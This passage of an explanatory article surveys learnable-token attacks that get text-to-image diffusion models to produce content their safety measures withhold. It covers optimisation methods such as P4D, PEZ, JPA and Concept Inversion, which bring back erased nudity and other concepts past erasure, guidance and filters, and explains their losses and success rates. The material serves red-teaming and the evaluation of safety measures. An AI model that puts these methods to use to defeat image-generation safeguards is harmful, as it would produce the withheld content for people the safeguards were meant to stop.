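# Learnable-token attacks on text-to-image diffusion models and what they cost to run

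## Text-to-image models, their prompts and their safety measures

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, first released publicly in 2022, is the model that safety researchers have studied most, because anyone can download its weights. It was trained on billions of captioned images from the open web, including nudity and gore, so it can generate such images too, and developers have tried several ways to prevent this.

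Learnable-token attacks test whether a text-to-image model's safety measures work. The tester uses an optimiser, a program that repeatedly adjusts a few positions in the prompt until the protected model (the target model) draws the content it is meant to withhold. This is a form of red-teaming, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines as structured probing with hostile inputs to expose a system's weaknesses.

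### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion first splits the prompt into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, as their text encoder, along with CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents it inside the model. The text encoder turns the prompt's sequence of embeddings into a new sequence, in which each token's vector also carries information about the tokens before it. Researchers call this output an embedding too, so the term can refer to either a single token or a whole prompt.

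The picture itself takes shape in a compressed form. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the diffusion process there because training the strongest models on raw pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. In their design an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller array $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. Between the two sits the denoiser, a network of the U-Net type that takes a partly noised latent and predicts the noise in it. Training minimises the denoising loss

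$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and $t$ is a random step number between 1 and a maximum $T$, with higher steps meaning heavier noise. Mixing $\epsilon$ into the latent at the strength for step $t$ gives $z_t$, and $c$ is the text encoder's output on the caption. The denoiser has weights $\theta$ and predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, captions, noise and steps. The loss is the squared error between the true and predicted noise, and it has no term for safety. The denoiser learns to use captions because they carry information about the picture under the noise, which helps to lower the error.

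Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser together on this loss. Stable Diffusion instead uses a pretrained CLIP text encoder and keeps it fixed, according to *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on automated searches for problematic prompts. A tester can therefore study the encoder without using the denoiser.

Text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image. The projection matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the text embeddings $c$ into keys $K=W_K c$ and values $V=W_V c$, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax gives each position in the image a set of weights over the tokens (an attention map), and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. Several safety measures modify parts of this computation.

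To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the denoiser for some 25 to 50 steps. At each step it computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

Classifier-free guidance uses a scale $\alpha$ greater than 1, commonly 7.5. A larger value makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

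### How much unsafe content comes out

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), the prompt set that most of this literature still uses. They searched Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords and phrases and kept the prompts that had produced the top results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts written by real users, in seven categories that include violence, self-harm and sexual content.

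They then generated ten images per prompt and ran two automatic detectors on them. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16, an earlier classifier from the same group, detects inappropriate content of any kind. An image counted as inappropriate if either detector flagged it. Both detectors make mistakes, and Q16 tends towards false alarms. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 without protection, 39% of all images counted as inappropriate, with rates between 34% and 52% across the categories. Yet a standard toxicity scorer for text rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

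### Filters, guidance and erasure

As that last figure shows, the cheapest safety measure, a filter on the words of the prompt, would miss most prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered a more drastic version that deletes the embeddings of offending tokens from the vocabulary. They found that this also breaks other prompts that share the deleted tokens, so removing one person named Clinton can spoil pictures of another. The concept also remains in the model, and a user can recover it by learning a new embedding.

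Stable Diffusion also ships with a classifier that checks each finished image and withholds any it flags as unsafe. Anyone who runs the open model on their own computer can turn this filter off. It offers much more protection on a hosted service, because the operator runs it and users have no access to it.

Guidance works during generation. A negative prompt names the unwanted concept, and the program puts the prediction for that concept in the place of the promptless prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, so that the exaggerated difference points away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues' paper, keeps the promptless prediction and adds a third, conditioned on a text $c_S$ that describes unsafe content:

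$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\right],\qquad \gamma=\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The weight $\mu$ is set separately for each element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt minus the unsafe prediction reaches a set threshold, which is meant to leave harmless parts of the image unchanged. Most settings also skip the correction for the first few steps to preserve the overall composition. On I2P, the share of flagged images fell from 39% to 29% with the weakest of four presets and to 9% with the strongest, compared with 18% for a negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the detectors' false-alarm rate is also about 9%. SLD needs no training, but anyone with the model weights can disable it by leaving out the term $\gamma$.

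Concept erasure is an answer to that weakness, because it changes the weights themselves. The reference method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They keep a frozen copy of the original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, and train a second copy $\theta$ so that its prediction for the concept $c$ matches

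$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the concept shifts the image, and the minus sign means the new weights are trained to shift it in the opposite direction. The procedure needs only the concept's name, since the model generates its own training images, and 1,000 update steps are enough. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles, which are triggered by the name in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

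Their own test on I2P looks good for ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the erased model 134. For comparison, they ran Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit images from the training data and retrained at a cost that the paper gives as 150,000 GPU-hours. It still produced 417. Erasure has a price in other pictures, however, and the strength $\eta$ sets it:

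| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Two other erasure methods appear in nearly every comparison. Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the denoiser to minimize the sum of squared values in the attention maps for the concept's tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that as few as 35 steps, about 30 seconds, can be enough. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no iterative training. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes it as a single least-squares update, solved in closed form, to the key and value projections $W_K$ and $W_V$. The update replaces the target concept while trying to preserve other concepts, according to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept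 Erasing* (2025) describes some later methods that edit the text encoder instead, or train against adversarial prompts.

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users cannot circumvent ESD even if they have the model's weights, so developers can safely release them. Their experiments did not test this claim, because they ran ordinary prompts through the erased model and did not try to recover the erased concept. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) showed that an ESD model could generate erased styles again after the experimenters trained a new word embedding on pictures of each style.

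### Why developers attack their own measures

People can find ways past a model's safety measures by hand, as Javier Rando and colleagues did in 2022 with a plainly worded prompt that got past Stable Diffusion's image filter. But they find them one at a time, and Chin and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to inspect a model before release needs a method that scales.

They also warn that a good score on a fixed prompt set can give a "false sense of safety". They selected 361 I2P nudity prompts for which plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity and ESD did not, so ESD's record on this set is perfect by construction. They then searched for a 16-token replacement for each prompt, and for 50.65% of the prompts they found one that brought the nudity back. Sixteen random tokens did so for only 0.95%, so gibberish alone does not explain the result. Random tokens scattered through the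 original prompt did so for 14.13%, which suggests that part of ESD's perfect record was luck.

One may object to testing with such prompts because hardly anyone would type them. Chin and colleagues reply that a model should not produce the content however unlikely the input, but they assert this requirement more than they argue for it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) give a better justification in *To Generate or Not?*. Research on image classifiers has long measured robustness by the worst case that an optimiser can find, and they apply that standard to erased models. A safety measure's performance with ordinary users is a separate quantity, and neither result can substitute for the other.

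An attack's success is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which a detector finds the withheld content in the output. Zhang, Jia and colleagues include prompts that already produce this content without an attack. When they tested an ESD model that should no longer draw churches, 14% of 50 prompts produced a church without an attack and 60% did after their search, so the search added 46 percentage points.

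### What the tester can get at

The search method depends on the tester's access to the target model. A tester with full access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the prompt's embeddings would change the loss. Zhang, Jia and colleagues assume full access, which is also realistic for outsiders when the model's weights are public.

A tester may instead have only a text encoder. CLIP is public, so anyone can measure how close its embeddings of two prompts are without having the denoiser. This takes little compute, but it doesn't reflect any changes an erasure method has made to the denoiser's weights.

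A tester with only query access can enter a prompt and see either a picture or a refusal. Most people have only this kind of access to hosted services such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Chin and colleagues found prompts on open models, then tried them on those two services without optimising against either.

A developer has full access to its own model and can test it with any of these attacks. The choice should depend on how the model will be released. Testing only through queries is too lenient if the weights will be public, because attackers will have full access too. A full-access attack on a hosted model assumes that the adversary has stolen the weights.

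### Which models the literature tests

Most published results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chin and colleagues used it for ESD and SLD, and version 2.0 for negative prompts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues built their targets on 1.4 by default. Researchers have kept using it out of habit. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* still used 1.4 as its unedited baseline in 2025, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, from October 2026, still uses ESD and UCE for comparison.

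Newer image generators work differently, so success rates from a 2022 model cannot be assumed to hold for them. The safety measures may not transfer either. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because the newer model's noise schedule disrupts the predictable denoising path that ESD relies on. That claim may be too strong, since *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which erases concepts from flow-matching models, the class that includes Stable Diffusion 3, lists ESD among its baselines. *SACE* (2026) studies Infinity-8B, an autoregressive model that builds an image by predicting it piece by piece and has no noise prediction for ESD to reverse. *SACE* applies ESD's principle to the model's cross-attention layers, but judges an exact closed-form edit that spares all other concepts intractable at that size.

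## What a learnable token is

A text encoder first looks up each token's embedding in a table $E$, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. When a person writes the prompt, the words determine which rows are used. A learnable token is a position in the prompt where an optimiser supplies the vector instead. The optimiser starts from some initial vector and takes hundreds or thousands of small gradient steps to lower an objective, such as the denoising loss. The weights of the text encoder and the denoiser stay fixed.

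Methods differ in which vectors they allow at that position, so only some of them give the tester text that a user could type.

### Any vector at all: textual inversion and Concept Inversion

The loosest version puts no restriction on the vector. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed it for a harmless purpose: they wanted a text-to-image model to draw a user's own teapot or toy from three to five photographs. Their method, textual inversion, adds a made-up word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and looks for the vector $v_*$ that best explains the photographs:

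$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y,v),t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$", and $c(y,v)$ is the text encoder's output when $v$ stands in for $S_*$. The loss is the same one used to train the model's weights $\theta$ on known captions, but textual inversion keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts only $v$, which represents one word of the caption.

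Gal and colleagues found that one vector per concept was enough. With two or three, the pictures resembled the photographs no more closely, and the made-up words combined less well with the rest of a sentence. They also found that vectors far from the embeddings of real words can capture more detail but behave less like words, since the model then tends to ignore instructions such as "on the moon".

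A tester can attack a model that is supposed to have lost a concept by using it to learn a token for that concept. Minh Pham and colleagues named this technique Concept Inversion in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. For each erased concept, they collected pictures from the web, 30 for an object and six for an artist's style, and optimised a single vector for 1,000 steps through the erased model. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.2% of the ESD models' pictures when the prompt named it, and in 60.1% when the learned vector replaced the name. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 77.9%.

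The results varied widely around the average. Parachutes reappeared in 94.2% of pictures and golf balls in 28.6%. Against Forget-Me-Not, churches and English springer spaniels did not reappear at all. These results do not support Pham and colleagues' claim that their attacks fully circumvent all seven methods they tested. They do note that the models that resisted the attacks can also produce poor images for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

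How well a learned vector works depends heavily on what the model already knows. Pham and colleagues used four film characters to test whether an unrestricted vector can make a model draw a concept it never learned. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two characters that seldom or never appear in a large public image collection of the kind used for training than for the two that appear often. In a smaller experiment, they trained one model on handwritten digits without the digit 0, and inversion again did worse on the missing digit. These results don't show that inversion can never produce a concept the model hasn't learned.

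In the same experiments, plain textual inversion failed against negative prompts and SLD, which leave the weights alone and correct the denoiser's prediction during generation. Textual inversion optimises the raw prediction, before this correction. Pham and colleagues had to include the correction in the objective, and for SLD they approximated it from a subset of the steps to save memory. With the changed objective, the average for objects rose from 28.6% to 76.2% against negative prompts, and from 23.0% to 79.5% against SLD's medium setting.

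A free continuous token doesn't match any entry in the model's vocabulary, so a person can't type it into an ordinary text box. They have to load it into the model's embedding table, which is easy if they have downloaded the weights.

### The nearest word at every step: PEZ

One way to get typeable text is to optimise a continuous token, then replace it with the nearest vocabulary entry. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work on language models found this ruins the result, because the nearest entry can be far away and was never evaluated during optimisation. Other methods project to the nearest entry after every step and continue from there. These can get stuck, and a small example shows why.

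Suppose a vocabulary has four entries with two-number embeddings: A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (2, 2). The objective is half the squared distance to the point (2, 0.5), so B is the best entry. The continuous token starts at (0.80, 0.25), and its nearest entry is A.

PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps both points in memory. It computes the gradient $g$ at the projected point and applies it to the continuous one:

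$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}_E(P),\qquad g=\nabla_{P'}\,\mathcal{L}(P'),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma g,$$

where $P$ is the continuous token, $P'$ the nearest row of $E$, $\mathcal{L}$ the objective and $\gamma$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. At A the gradient is (−2, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.2 the continuous token moves by (0.40, 0.10), crosses the halfway line between A and B, and projects to B. With a rate of 0.06 it moves by only (0.12, 0.03), and the projected token stays the same.

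| | Continuous token | Nearest entry | Objective at that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.25) | A | 2.125 |
| One step, rate 0.2 | (1.20, 0.35) | B | 0.125 |
| One step, rate 0.06 | (0.92, 0.28) | A | 2.125 |
| Two steps, rate 0.06 | (1.04, 0.31) | B | 0.125 |

PEZ keeps the continuous value (0.92, 0.28), so the next step completes the move. A method that continues from the projected point would return to A, at (0, 0), after each step and repeat the same short step forever. It could leave A only with a learning rate above 0.5. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues' tests on language models used learning rates of 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ and 1 to 10 for two methods that re-project at every step. They took the idea of keeping a continuous value from work on neural networks with binary weights, where it had solved a similar problem.

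PEZ has no natural stopping point. If the run at rate 0.2 continues from (1.20, 0.35), the gradient at B raises the second coordinate by 0.1 at each step. After seven more steps the token projects to D, where the objective is nine times higher than at B, and the next step brings it back. Users of PEZ therefore keep the best prompt seen during the run. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of optimisers for discrete text, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and returned the prompt whose CLIP embedding was closest to the image. Chin and colleagues' search, P4D (Prompting4Debugging), takes its update rule from PEZ. They generate a test picture every 50 steps and keep the prompt whose picture best matches the one they want to reproduce.

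PEZ is still used outside safety work. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-implements it as a baseline for learning image-classification prompts.

### A weighted mixture of all words: JPA

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, take a different route to typeable text. Their attack, JPA, gives each learnable position a score for every one of the $L$ entries in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores $s_{i1},\dots,s_{iL}$ for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to one, and the text encoder receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

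$$e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\exp(s_{ik})}{\sum_{h=1}^{L}\exp(s_{ih})}\,E_k .$$

The optimiser adjusts the scores to bring the text encoder's output close to a target embedding. When it finishes, the highest-scoring entry fills the position.

JPA's average changes smoothly with the scores, so its gradient is exact. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest vocabulary entry and applies it to the continuous token, because a small change to that token usually leaves its nearest entry unchanged, so the true gradient of the projection is zero almost everywhere. However, JPA trains more numbers per position: 49,408 with CLIP's vocabulary, compared with several hundred for PEZ's single embedding.

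JPA optimizes a weighted average of token embeddings but returns the single token with the highest weight, which can be a bad token. In the four-word vocabulary, let the weights be 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.25 for D. The average is (1.1, 0.6), where the objective is only 0.41, but JPA returns A, where the objective is 2.125. B, the entry nearest to the average, would have been a much better choice. The problem shrinks as one weight approaches 1, since the average then nearly equals a real embedding, but the formula doesn't force this to happen.

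A mixture is also more constrained than a free continuous token. Any weighted average of A, B, C and D lies within the square they form, while a free token can be anywhere in the plane.

| Form | What the optimiser adjusts | What the text encoder receives during the search | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuous token (textual inversion, Concept Inversion) | One vector per position | That vector | A vector that nobody can type |
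| Projected token (PEZ, P4D) | One vector per position | The nearest vocabulary entry | Text |
| Softmax mixture (JPA) | One score per vocabulary entry and position | A weighted average of all entries | Text, after picking the top score |

The middle column matters as much to a defender as the last one. P4D tests real token sequences on the target during its search, but JPA evaluates averages that no user could enter, so the text it returns needs a separate test. The text that PEZ and JPA return can look equally odd to a reader, since both draw on the whole vocabulary, which includes emojis and word fragments as well as ordinary words.

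### Where the learnable tokens go

P4D has two variants. P4D-N discards the original prompt and optimises $N$ randomly initialised tokens, with $N=16$ by default. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a learnable token after every $K$ of its tokens, with $K=3$ by default, so a longer prompt gets more learnable tokens. JPA puts learnable tokens before the whole prompt, using seven in its main experiments. UnlearnDiffAtk, the search that Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran against the model without churches, also adds a few tokens at the front. For nudity, Concept Inversion places its one learned vector before each I2P prompt.

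A learnable token's position affects how much of the prompt's encoding it can change. CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on those before it, so a token at the front can alter the encoding of every word that follows, while one inserted halfway leaves the first half's encoding unchanged. The denoiser receives all the output vectors in either case.

Keeping the original words preserves more of the meaning. Chin and colleagues compared the optimised prompts with the originals, using a small language model for the texts and CLIP for the pictures. For P4D-K, the texts became more similar as $K$ grew and the insertions became rarer. For P4D-N, the pictures were far more similar than the texts at every prompt length. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell from a P4D-N prompt what the picture will show, while a P4D-K prompt still contains the original request, with tokens inserted between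 its words.

P4D-N and P4D-K performed similarly for nudity on ESD, succeeding on 50.65% and 47.19% of prompts, but on ESD models with French horns removed, the rates were 62.62% and 29.50%. Chin and colleagues describe the two variants as comparable in strength, which fits only the first result. The gap might arise because a short prompt has few places for P4D-K to insert tokens, but they did not test this.

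The kept words also contribute to the attack's success. On ESD nudity, random insertions into the original prompt succeeded far more often than 16 random tokens alone. Optimisation therefore raised the success rate by about 33 percentage points for the insertion variant and about 50 for the replacement variant. Comparing placements requires a matching random baseline for each.

### Techniques that look similar

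Word substitution swaps words for synonyms or rearranges them, and people or simple programs can do it without gradients. Chin and colleagues tested a crude variant that shuffles the words of the original prompt. Shuffling takes much less compute than P4D's search but can match it on some targets. It succeeded on 11.36% of ESD's nudity prompts, far below P4D, but on 27.74% for the strictest setting of SLD, where P4D-N succeeded on 25.67%.

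The boundary of what counts as a learnable token is not sharp. AutoPrompt, an earlier method for language models that Wen and colleagues discuss, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for a position, then tests them. It never maintains a continuous vector, but an optimiser still decides what the position contains. It therefore counts as a learnable-token method under the definition used here, while swapping in synonyms from a thesaurus does not.

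Another approach uses a language model to write the test prompts. Researchers have red-teamed other language models this way, with one model writing questions and a classifier scoring the replies. The prompts read like ordinary sentences because the generator has learned to produce those. An optimiser that adjusts token vectors doesn't favour fluent text unless its objective includes a fluency term, which Wen and colleagues added in their language experiments. JPA uses ChatGPT only to supply the pairs of opposite words that define its target embedding, and an optimiser picks the tokens.

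Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects its output for every later prompt. Pham and colleagues call fine-tuning a trivial way to bring back an erased concept, since anyone with enough example pictures could retrain the model to draw it, so they exclude it from their threat model. A learnable token leaves the weights unchanged, so if the concept reappears, the released model could already draw it given the right input.

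### Why the continuous tokens in P4D did worse

Each P4D variant has a counterpart without projection, which Chin and colleagues call Soft Prompting. It uses the same token placement and goal, but its tokens are continuous and unconstrained. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which each search recovered the withheld content.

| Target and content | Test prompts | Replace prompt: continuous | Replace prompt: projected (P4D-N) | Insert tokens: continuous | Insert tokens: projected (P4D-K) |
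|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 361 | 13.32 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 47.19 |
| SLD-Max, nudity | 204 | 25.00 | 25.67 | 33.55 | 38.69 |
| SLD-Strong, nudity | 112 | 33.33 | 34.03 | 30.39 | 37.84 |
| Negative prompt, nudity | 209 | 20.13 | 25.44 | 21.79 | 20.36 |
| SLD-Max, all of I2P | 1,667 | 21.80 | 22.05 | 21.16 | 25.54 |
| ESD, cars | 91 | 33.73 | 40.42 | 41.54 | 34.87 |
| ESD, French horns | 200 | 25.02 | 62.62 | 30.14 | 29.50 |

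When the learnable tokens replace the prompt, projection does better than the continuous version in every row. Two of its leads are very large, both against ESD. Others are negligible, such as the 0.7-point lead on SLD-Strong, which is less than one prompt out of 112. When the tokens go between the original words, the continuous version does better in three of the seven rows.

This is odd, because every sequence of real tokens is also a sequence of vectors. The continuous search could in principle have returned the same vectors as P4D-N, or vectors with a lower objective value. Its poor result on ESD must come from the way it searched, or from a mismatch between the objective and the final picture. Chin and colleagues don't test either possibility.

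The optimiser settings could explain the baseline's result, because the learning rate may have been too high for it. The paper lists only one set of settings, with a learning rate of 0.1, the same rate that Wen and colleagues used for PEZ on images. PEZ needs steps large enough to move a token from one vocabulary entry to the next. A free continuous token doesn't have to cross those gaps, and Concept Inversion used a rate of only 0.005.

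Projection may also help by keeping the search near real words. P4D's objective compares the two models' noise predictions at one noise level at a time, whereas the finished picture depends on 25 successive steps. A vector far from any real word might satisfy that comparison and still produce a poor picture. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they optimised prompts against CLIP and then used them in Stable Diffusion 2. On web images, pictures from eight continuous tokens scored 0.408 for similarity to the target image, and pictures from eight PEZ tokens scored 0.697, although both models use the same text encoder. But when they tested prompts on the same model they had optimised them on, the continuous version did better, sorting news articles by topic with 92.76% accuracy against 77.06% for PEZ. P4D resembles this second case more closely because it optimises and tests on the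 same target model, so the failed transfer to Stable Diffusion 2 is only a loose analogy.

The near ties on SLD may have a separate cause. SLD's correction was active during both searches and may have hidden any difference between them by making both less effective. Chin and colleagues found more successful prompts with P4D when they switched the correction off during optimisation. Pham and colleagues also had trouble with plain textual inversion on SLD, which fits this explanation.

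Their results are also a reason not to generalize from the table to all continuous tokens. Concept Inversion restored French horns in 81.6% of an ESD model's pictures with one continuous vector, while P4D's continuous baseline used 16 vectors and succeeded on 25.02% of prompts. The exact difference between these percentages isn't meaningful, because the two tests used different ESD models and different classifiers, and Concept Inversion learned from 30 real photographs while P4D imitated one generated picture at a time. Still, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that continuous tokens are weak against ESD.

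P4D's other continuous comparison is also inconclusive. Chin and colleagues ran textual inversion and got 11.91% on ESD nudity, but they learned the vector on unprotected Stable Diffusion before testing it on the erased model, whereas Concept Inversion optimises the vector through the erased model.

Rerunning the baseline at several learning rates and reporting the final value of the objective for both searches would distinguish the main explanations. If the continuous tokens end with a higher objective than the projected ones, the optimiser failed. If they end with a lower objective but still produce fewer unsafe pictures, the objective is a poor predictor of the picture once the search leaves the vocabulary. Until then, developers who plan to release model weights should test with both kinds of token, because the low success rate of P4D's continuous baseline is weak evidence that a well-tuned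 continuous attack would fail.

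## Searches guided by the image model

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use gradients computed through the target model's denoiser. At each update, the tester adds noise to a picture that shows the withheld content and has the target model predict that noise under the current prompt. The optimiser then changes the learnable tokens to move the prediction closer to an unprotected reference model's prediction in P4D, or to the added noise itself in UnlearnDiffAtk.

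The choice of goal determines whether the search needs a second model. Published tests also disagree about which goal works better.

### Imitating the unprotected model: P4D

Chin and colleagues begin with a prompt for which plain Stable Diffusion, their reference model, draws the unwanted content and the target model does not. The reference model draws the picture, and adding the noise for step $t$ to its latent gives $z_t$. Both denoisers then predict the noise in this same $z_t$, the reference model under the original prompt and the target model under the learnable one. P4D minimises the squared difference between their predictions:

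$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P4D}}=\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c',t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the fixed weights of the reference and target models. The text encoder outputs $c$ for the original prompt and $c'$ for the learnable one. P4D projects the learnable prompt's tokens onto the vocabulary at each update.

ESD has learned to predict differently when the prompt contains the concept's name, but another sequence of tokens may still produce the original model's prediction. If the two models make the same prediction at every step of generation, they remove the same noise and end with the same picture.

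In their main tests on SLD and negative prompts, Chin and colleagues apply the safety guidance to the target's prediction before computing the loss. This step is optional, and they found more successful prompts without it. Each search makes 3,000 updates, each using one noisy latent.

### Deriving the P4D loss

Chin and colleagues justify this loss by intuition, while *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) derives it by comparing the two models' entire generation processes. Generation passes through a chain of latents, from pure noise $z_T$ to the finished $z_0$. Each model assigns a probability to every possible chain, and the tester wants a $c'$ for which the target's probabilities under $c'$ resemble the reference model's under $c$. The paper measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average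 log ratio of the two probabilities over chains that the reference model generates.

Each latent depends only on the one before it, so the probability of a chain is a product of single-step probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models and cancels, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c')\big)\Big].$$

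Each single step is a normal distribution with a variance that the models do not learn. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The mean depends linearly on the predicted noise, so the whole expression becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Big[w_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c',t)\right\|_2^2\Big],$$

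where the weight $w_t$ depends only on the step. P4D's loss is one term of this sum without its weight, and Hsu and colleagues accordingly call P4D a special case of their formulation. If P4D draws a new $t$ for each update, its updates follow the unweighted sum on average.

The match is approximate. In the derivation, the noisy latents come from the reference model's own path through generation, whereas P4D adds noise to the finished picture. The two kinds of latents should be similar for a well-trained model. Classifier-free guidance, which the derivation leaves out, creates a larger gap. If the two models agree without a prompt, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies any remaining mismatch between their prompted predictions by 7.5. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee the intended picture, which is a good reason for P4D to generate test pictures during the search.

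Hsu and colleagues list four practical limits of this approach. The tester needs the target's weights and an unprotected model, and may need many samples to estimate the expectation. The two models must also have similar architectures for their noise predictions to be comparable. Ring-A-Bell, the attack Hsu and colleagues propose, avoids these requirements by using only a text encoder.

### What P4D found

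P4D's two variants each brought nudity back for about half of ESD's test prompts. Chin and colleagues generated three pictures per optimised prompt and counted a success if the detector flagged any of them. At least one variant succeeded for 66.58% of the prompts, so both succeeded for only about a third. When one variant fails on a prompt, the other may therefore well succeed.

The attack succeeded less often against the methods that guide generation, with rates between 20% and 39% for nudity. Chin and colleagues suggest that ESD's fine-tuning may only break the link between certain words and the content. The comparison between targets is rough, however, because each was tested only on prompts that it had blocked. ESD had blocked the most, so its test set may include prompts that the other targets had already failed to block.

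The recovered pictures did not depend much on the random seed, which fixes the starting noise. Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt with ten new seeds. On average, the P4D-N prompts found on ESD worked with 7.4 of the ten seeds, and those found on the strictest SLD setting worked with 9.6.

Chin and colleagues also compared P4D-N with Advprompt, a search that Maus and colleagues designed for models whose gradients are unavailable. Each method ran ten searches per target. Against ESD, P4D-N recovered nudity nine times and Advprompt once. P4D-N did better in six of the seven comparisons; the exception was negative prompts, where Advprompt succeeded four times and P4D-N three. Ten searches is a small sample, and Chin and colleagues had to adapt Advprompt to the task and started it from a short template that names the concept. Still, the results suggest that the denoiser's gradients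 help a great deal on most targets.

### The diffusion classifier

UnlearnDiffAtk, the search that got an ESD model to draw churches again, does not use the reference model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues based it on the observation that a diffusion model able to draw a picture from a description can also be used to determine which description fits a given picture.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, worked this out for ordinary image classification. Given a picture $x$ and candidate descriptions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, Bayes' rule gives

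$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_j)} .$$

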